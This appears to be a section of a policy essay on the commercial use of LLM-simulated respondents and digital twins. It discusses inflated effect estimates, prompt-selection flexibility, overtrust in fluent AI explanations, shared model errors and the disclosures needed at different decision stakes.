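Firms now sell simulated answers to people who set prices, run campaigns and design health programmes. The errors described so far can therefore lead to harmful decisions in several ways.

### Who uses simulated people

Simile is a California start-up co-founded by Joon Sung Park, who helped create the simulated town of 25 agents. The Next Web's *To find out what customers think, this $2bn startup asks their AI twins* (2026) reports that it has raised $200 million at a valuation of $2 billion. Its clients include the pharmacy chain CVS, the consultancy Deloitte and the investment firm Wealthfront. Huxiu's *AI开始预测人类* (2026), a Chinese overview of the industry, describes 400,000 digital twins that Simile built for CVS to help get patients to take their medicines as prescribed. This is close to a policy question, because CVS needs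 to know how much a reminder or a lower price would change what patients do.

Simile's head of product says its model is 85% to 99% accurate, depending on the scenario and population, according to The Star's *To know what your customers think, just ask their AI twins* (2026). The company tested the model against new answers from human panellists, so the figure seems to measure how well it predicts people's answers rather than the effects of a policy.

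Aaru, a rival that has worked for the accountancy firm EY and for McDonald's, became known for its election forecasts. In June 2024 it predicted the result of a New York primary to within 371 votes (Albergotti 2024, *No people, no problem*). That November it wrongly predicted a narrow win for Kamala Harris (Mendoza 2024, *AI polling company defends wrong predictions on the US election*). Two elections are too few to judge its accuracy. One of its founders now tells clients "Do not trust our model" (Roytburg 2026, *A 21-year-old cofounder's sales pitch*).

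Political campaigns have been experimenting with simulated voters for several years. Marginal Revolution's *Using AI in politics* (2023) quotes a British campaign strategist who had already tried synthetic focus groups and polls. At a Harvard event in September 2026, strategists from both US parties predicted that pollsters would build synthetic groups of voters to test messages on people who are hard to reach by phone (Pazzanese, *You like Ike*, 2026).

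There is less evidence of government use. eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* (2025) reports that public institutions are increasingly turning to such tools, but it names no agency. Government Transformation's *Permission to go*, a profile of a founder of the British firm Electric Twin, gives the firm's accuracy as 96% and describes what its product "would mean" for the UK government. The profile promotes the product but does not document any government use of it.

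Outside checks of simulated respondents are few, and many come from firms that sell access to human respondents. For Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, Morris, Leff and Enns used GPT-6 Sol to forecast 14 US Senate races five weeks before the vote. The typical error in the margin was 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 for averages of real polls on the same day, and the simulation picked 9 winners to the polls' 10. Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can't replace human measurement, finds Prolific study* reports that Prolific, another survey company, tried to reproduce the answers of 996 Americans and concluded that simulation suits exploratory work but can't replace measurement. A more favourable study, described by CMOtech UK, found that answers from Electric Twin's simulated respondents mostly fell within the range of several human samples.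 All three checks concern votes or opinions rather than the effects of a policy.

### Inflated effects and the break-even point

Suppose a programme costs $200 a person and the city values each added job at $4,000. The programme breaks even if it raises employment by 200/4,000, or 5 percentage points. For every 1,000 people:

| Effect | Added jobs | Value of the jobs | Cost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
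| 8 points | 80 | $320,000 | $200,000 | +$120,000 |
| 5 points | 50 | $200,000 | $200,000 | 0 |
| 3 points | 30 | $120,000 | $200,000 | −$80,000 |

If a simulation predicts an effect of 8 points and the true effect is 3, the city loses $80,000 when it expected to gain $120,000. In survey experiments, GPT-4 predicted effects twice their true size. The same error here would still lead to a loss, since a true effect of 4 points loses the city $40,000.

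How much an inflated estimate matters depends on the break-even point. If the programme cost $20 a person, an effect of half a point would be enough for it to pay for itself, and the city could go ahead whether the effect was 3 points or 8. It therefore makes sense to work out the break-even point before running any simulation, which also makes it harder to move the threshold after a disappointing result.

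Some simulated effects are suspiciously large. In Ipsos' *Marginal Moments*, AI personas read statements from local candidates during a UK general election, and four out of five then preferred a candidate from a party they hadn't favoured before. If real voters switched that easily, every seat would be marginal. Ipsos considers the personas most useful in early creative work.

### Choosing the prompt that gives the preferred answer

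An analyst who simulates people must choose a model, a prompt, which personal details to include and the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models to simulate human data*, tried 252 combinations of such choices. Each combination simulated the same 85 people answering two questionnaires, one on whether the world is just and one on feelings towards Black and white Americans.

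The correlation between the two sets of answers was 0.26 among the real people and ranged from −0.40 to 0.78 in the simulations. The most accurate setup, which used GPT-3.5, gave 0.24 at a temperature of 1, −0.18 at 1.5 and zero at 0.5. An analyst could have defended any of these settings and reported a positive link, a negative link or none.

Human data also vary by chance, especially with only 85 people. When Cummins split them in half at random, the correlations in the two halves typically differed by 0.24, while the typical simulation differed from the human correlation by 0.26. A larger human sample would reduce this variation, but simulating more people would not make the different setups agree. Choosing a setup by one test doesn't solve the problem, because setups that ranked individuals more accurately tended to be slightly worse at recovering the correlation. In a second study, Cummins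 applied 66 setups to a well-known published simulation, and their agreement with the human results ranged from 0.23 to 0.84.

Nobody has to cheat for this to mislead. Suppose the programme's true effect is 3 points, and reasonable prompts give estimates that average 3 but vary with a standard deviation of 4. One prompt has a 10.6% chance of giving 8 points or more. If the analyst tries ten prompts, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one does so is

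1 − 0.894¹⁰ ≈ 0.67.

An analyst who runs ten simulations and regards the first nine as drafts will report only the tenth, without meaning to mislead. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) examines a related task, in which models label texts for researchers, and suggests how far deliberate selection could distort results. In 68.3% of cases where a true effect existed, some choice of model and prompt produced a significant effect in the opposite direction.

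The model may also change even if the analyst keeps the same prompt. In the opinion piece *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters* (2026), Allen Porter cites a comparison with a major US election survey in which results shifted when the researchers repeated it after a model update. In the same comparison, 48% of the estimated relationships differed significantly from those in the human data, and nearly a third of those that differed had the wrong sign.

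*Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo et al., 2026) warns that party factions may commission simulations until they get the result they want, which it calls "results shopping". Parties already leak results from human focus groups selectively, but each extra group takes weeks to organise, while an extra simulation takes minutes. The best protection is to write down several reasonable setups and the break-even point in advance, run all the setups, and publish every result.

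### Trusting an answer because its explanation is fluent

Officials usually see a simulated effect together with an explanation of it. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested how explanations affect people who use an AI's help to answer questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam. Judging from the reported figures, the AI was right on 60% of the questions.

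| Shown with the AI's answer | Agreed with right answers (%) | Corrected wrong answers (%) | Overall accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5 | 27.5 | 48.5 |
| Its probability | 55.0 | 35.0 | 47.0 |
| An expert's explanation | 68.3 | 36.2 | 55.5 |
| A language model's explanation | 89.2 | 47.5 | 72.5 |

The model's explanations helped people accept right answers and catch wrong ones, which is evidence against distrusting all explanations. But people still failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes. Readers have less chance of finding the flaw in an explanation of why a course will raise employment by 8 points because, unlike an LSAT question, it doesn't contain everything needed to check the reasoning. *Is That Clear?* (2026) summarises earlier research in which explanations made people more likely to accept both correct and incorrect advice.

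Stating confidence has mixed effects. In the LSAT experiment, adding probabilities led people to correct more wrong answers but agree with fewer right ones, and their overall accuracy hardly changed. *Is That Clear?* cites other research showing that people rely less on a model when its answers include first-person expressions of uncertainty, and that showing sources helps people reject wrong answers. Sources seem more useful for policy because an official can look up the trial behind a figure.

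In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people learned to rely less on a bad adviser when they were told whether its earlier advice was right. Without that feedback, they let a model reverse their beliefs 89% of the time if they had started out unsure, and 44% of the time if they had been confident. Even with feedback, a consistently unhelpful model persuaded unsure people 61% of the time and confident people 21% of the time. An official considering an untried policy is probably unsure, and may wait years for feedback. If the city launches the programme everywhere at once, there may be no untrained group to compare with, and the feedback may never come.

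Getting the same answer when the question is repeated can add to the false assurance. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (2025) cites research in which people responded more to the consistency of a model's answers than to their correctness.

### Many advisers with one model's error

A councillor might seek a second opinion from another consultancy without knowing that both firms use the same model. If each adviser's error has a standard deviation of σ and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the average of k advisers has an error with a standard deviation of

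σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k).

If ten advisers are each typically off by 4 points, averaging their estimates reduces the typical error to 1.3 points if their errors are independent, but only to 3.6 points if their errors have a correlation of 0.8. In the correlated case, the nine extra opinions add very little.

Different models can share errors too. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) compares 14,000 simulated people with real survey answers on ten questions. Gemini and GPT-5-mini erred in the same direction on eight of them. For example, Gemini overstated people's interest in politics by 0.79 SD and GPT-5-mini by 0.64 SD. But on whether most people can be trusted, Gemini was 0.56 SD too low and GPT-5-mini 0.49 SD too high, so averaging the two would have removed nearly all of the error. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) tested six models on two US surveys,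 and all six made respondents too similar to one another. Both papers found errors in simulated opinions. Whether models share errors in simulated effects to the same degree is still an open question, which matters to anyone who treats agreement between models as confirmation.

Getting simulated people to debate the issue doesn't supply independent views either. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) recreated a 2017 public consultation in South Korea on whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. The simulated participants, built from real respondents' records, debated in 83 groups of six. They didn't reproduce the real panel's starting opinions or the way those opinions changed. Debating also didn't consistently bring them closer to the panel than reflecting alone did.

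The same error can also affect many places at once. If 50 cities cancel a good programme because of the same wrong forecast, none of them will still be running it to show the others that the forecast was wrong.

### No assumption for an affected person to dispute

Suppose the city closes its course to people over 50 because simulated jobseekers of that age gained nothing from it, and a 55-year-old asks why. The city can show her only the prompt and the simulated replies. She can say that the result is wrong, but she has no particular claim to disprove. If the city had used a causal model instead, it could tell her that it assumed local employers rarely hire people over 50 for the jobs in question, and she could name employers who do.

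Breaking results down by group helps a little. In the loan simulation, every household with a decision-maker aged 65 or over put off the purchase, and a pensioner who saw this result could object to it. *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* argues that communities should be able to "see, contest, and correct how they are represented". eWEEK adds that accuracy alone doesn't make a decision legitimate, because consultation also gives the people affected a voice.

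Another risk is that politicians will treat simulated opinion as the public's view. In Karpas (2026), *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, the communication scholar Jennifer Stromer-Galley worries that leaders will learn from an AI what the public supposedly thinks, then repeat it until it shapes what people actually think. This concern is plausible, but she does not claim to have measured the effect.

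### The costs of waiting

Much of this predates language models. Officials have always trusted fluent colleagues and commissioned convenient reports, and a minister's hunch has no stated assumptions either. Vivalt argues that a forecast only has to beat the guess it replaces, and that argument therefore applies to harms as well as to accuracy. Asking people is also expensive. A ten-minute survey of 1,000 people costs tens of thousands of dollars, according to Ambuj Tewari in an article that QOSHE reposted as *AI is replacing humans in responding to some surveys* (2026). Novelli and colleagues accept that simulated focus groups may benefit a party that has never been able to afford real ones.

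A trial also delays a programme that may work. Suppose the $200 programme would serve 10,000 people a year, and the city thinks effects of 8 points and 3 points are equally likely. Launching now would gain $1.2 million a year if the effect is 8 points and lose $800,000 if it is 3, an average gain of $200,000 a year. A trial would take one year, cost $300,000 and show which figure is right. The city would then run the programme only if the effect is 8 points, for an average gain of $600,000 in each later year.

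| Years until the programme would end | Launch now | Trial first |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $400,000 | $300,000 |
| 3 | $600,000 | $900,000 |

The city should act on the forecast if the programme will last two years, and run the trial if it will last longer. This comparison assumes that a city that launches now never learns the true effect. But the city could learn it, and avoid much of the trial's delay, by allocating the first year's places by lottery. The case for a trial is stronger if the programme would be hard to close.

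### Matching the evidence to the decision

In *Frontiers in Making up People*, the computer scientist Ben Recht (2026) separates forecasting from measurement. A forecast concerns something that will happen and that people can count, such as ballots. Recht considers models excellent at forecasting, citing Vivalt's results, but he objects to using simulated people to measure what real people think. In his view, the papers on the subject "come out with whatever they want to see" and can't explain why simulated people within a demographic group are so alike. He also doubts human polls, asking why anyone should trust an online survey panel.

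On this view, the city may use a model to forecast how many trainees will find work, because it can later count how many did. But it should ask jobseekers whether they would think a compulsory course fair. A record of past accuracy is the right evidence to ask for only with the first kind of question, and even there some forecasts may be unreliable.

Novelli and colleagues also begin with what the simulation is for. They would never let one replace a human focus group when a party wants to learn how voters make sense of an issue together, because simulated participants agree too readily and minority views tend to disappear. When a party wants to compare messages, their advice depends on the stakes and on how much human data the simulation uses. They accept personas with no data behind them for internal brainstorming. For limited choices that are fairly easy to reverse, they recommend simulations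 built from real data, with some checking by people. For paid advertising and other high-stakes uses, a party may use the simulation for ideas about what to test next, but human groups or experiments have to support the final choice. The proposal is reasoned, but nobody has yet shown that parties decide better when they follow it.

The same approach can be adapted to public policy. Each level in this table should include the disclosures from the one above.

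| Use | Harm if the estimate is wrong | What the answer should disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing ideas for a pilot | A wasted pilot, or a good idea that nobody tries | That no real person took part; the model and method; the range; the details it had to assume |
| A launch that the city can reverse | Money and some lost months | Every setup tried and its result; the break-even effect; the method's record on similar programmes; the result that would end the programme |
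| A launch in place of a trial | Lasting losses, perhaps with no comparison group to reveal them | The trial or data behind the size of the effect; each assumption and how the answer changes if it fails; who would lose; how they can object |

For the $200 programme, a good screening answer might give a forecast of 4 points with an 80% range from −1 to 9, and note that it assumes a twelve-week course and uses no data from the city. A pilot is the sensible next step because the range extends well to both sides of the 5-point threshold. At the bottom level, where a model has only simulated the effect, the answer should include a statement that the estimate can't justify the decision. The analyst has to add the items that the model can't supply, such as the setups the analyst tried and discarded.

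A general warning such as Aaru's gives clients nothing specific to check. A "confidence model" that predicts the accuracy of each simulation would be more useful, and Simile plans to build one, according to PYMNTS's *Simile Raises $200 Million for AI Digital Twin Service*. The model's value for policy will depend on whether Simile tests it against measured effects as well as survey answers.

Screening is a low-stakes use of simulation, but it can hide the simulation's mistakes. Novelli and colleagues imagine a political party that simulates reactions to three messages, drops the weakest and tests the others on voters. If the simulation was wrong about the dropped message, the party never finds out. A city could guard against this by occasionally piloting an idea that the model ranked low.

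Novelli and colleagues also expect parties that rely on simulations for several elections to lose the ability to run and interpret research with people. They argue that interpreting a silence in a focus group takes regular practice, in response to the anticipated objection that people once said the same about calculators. A city that stops running trials could likewise have no one left who knows how to run one when a decision is too important to leave to a forecast.
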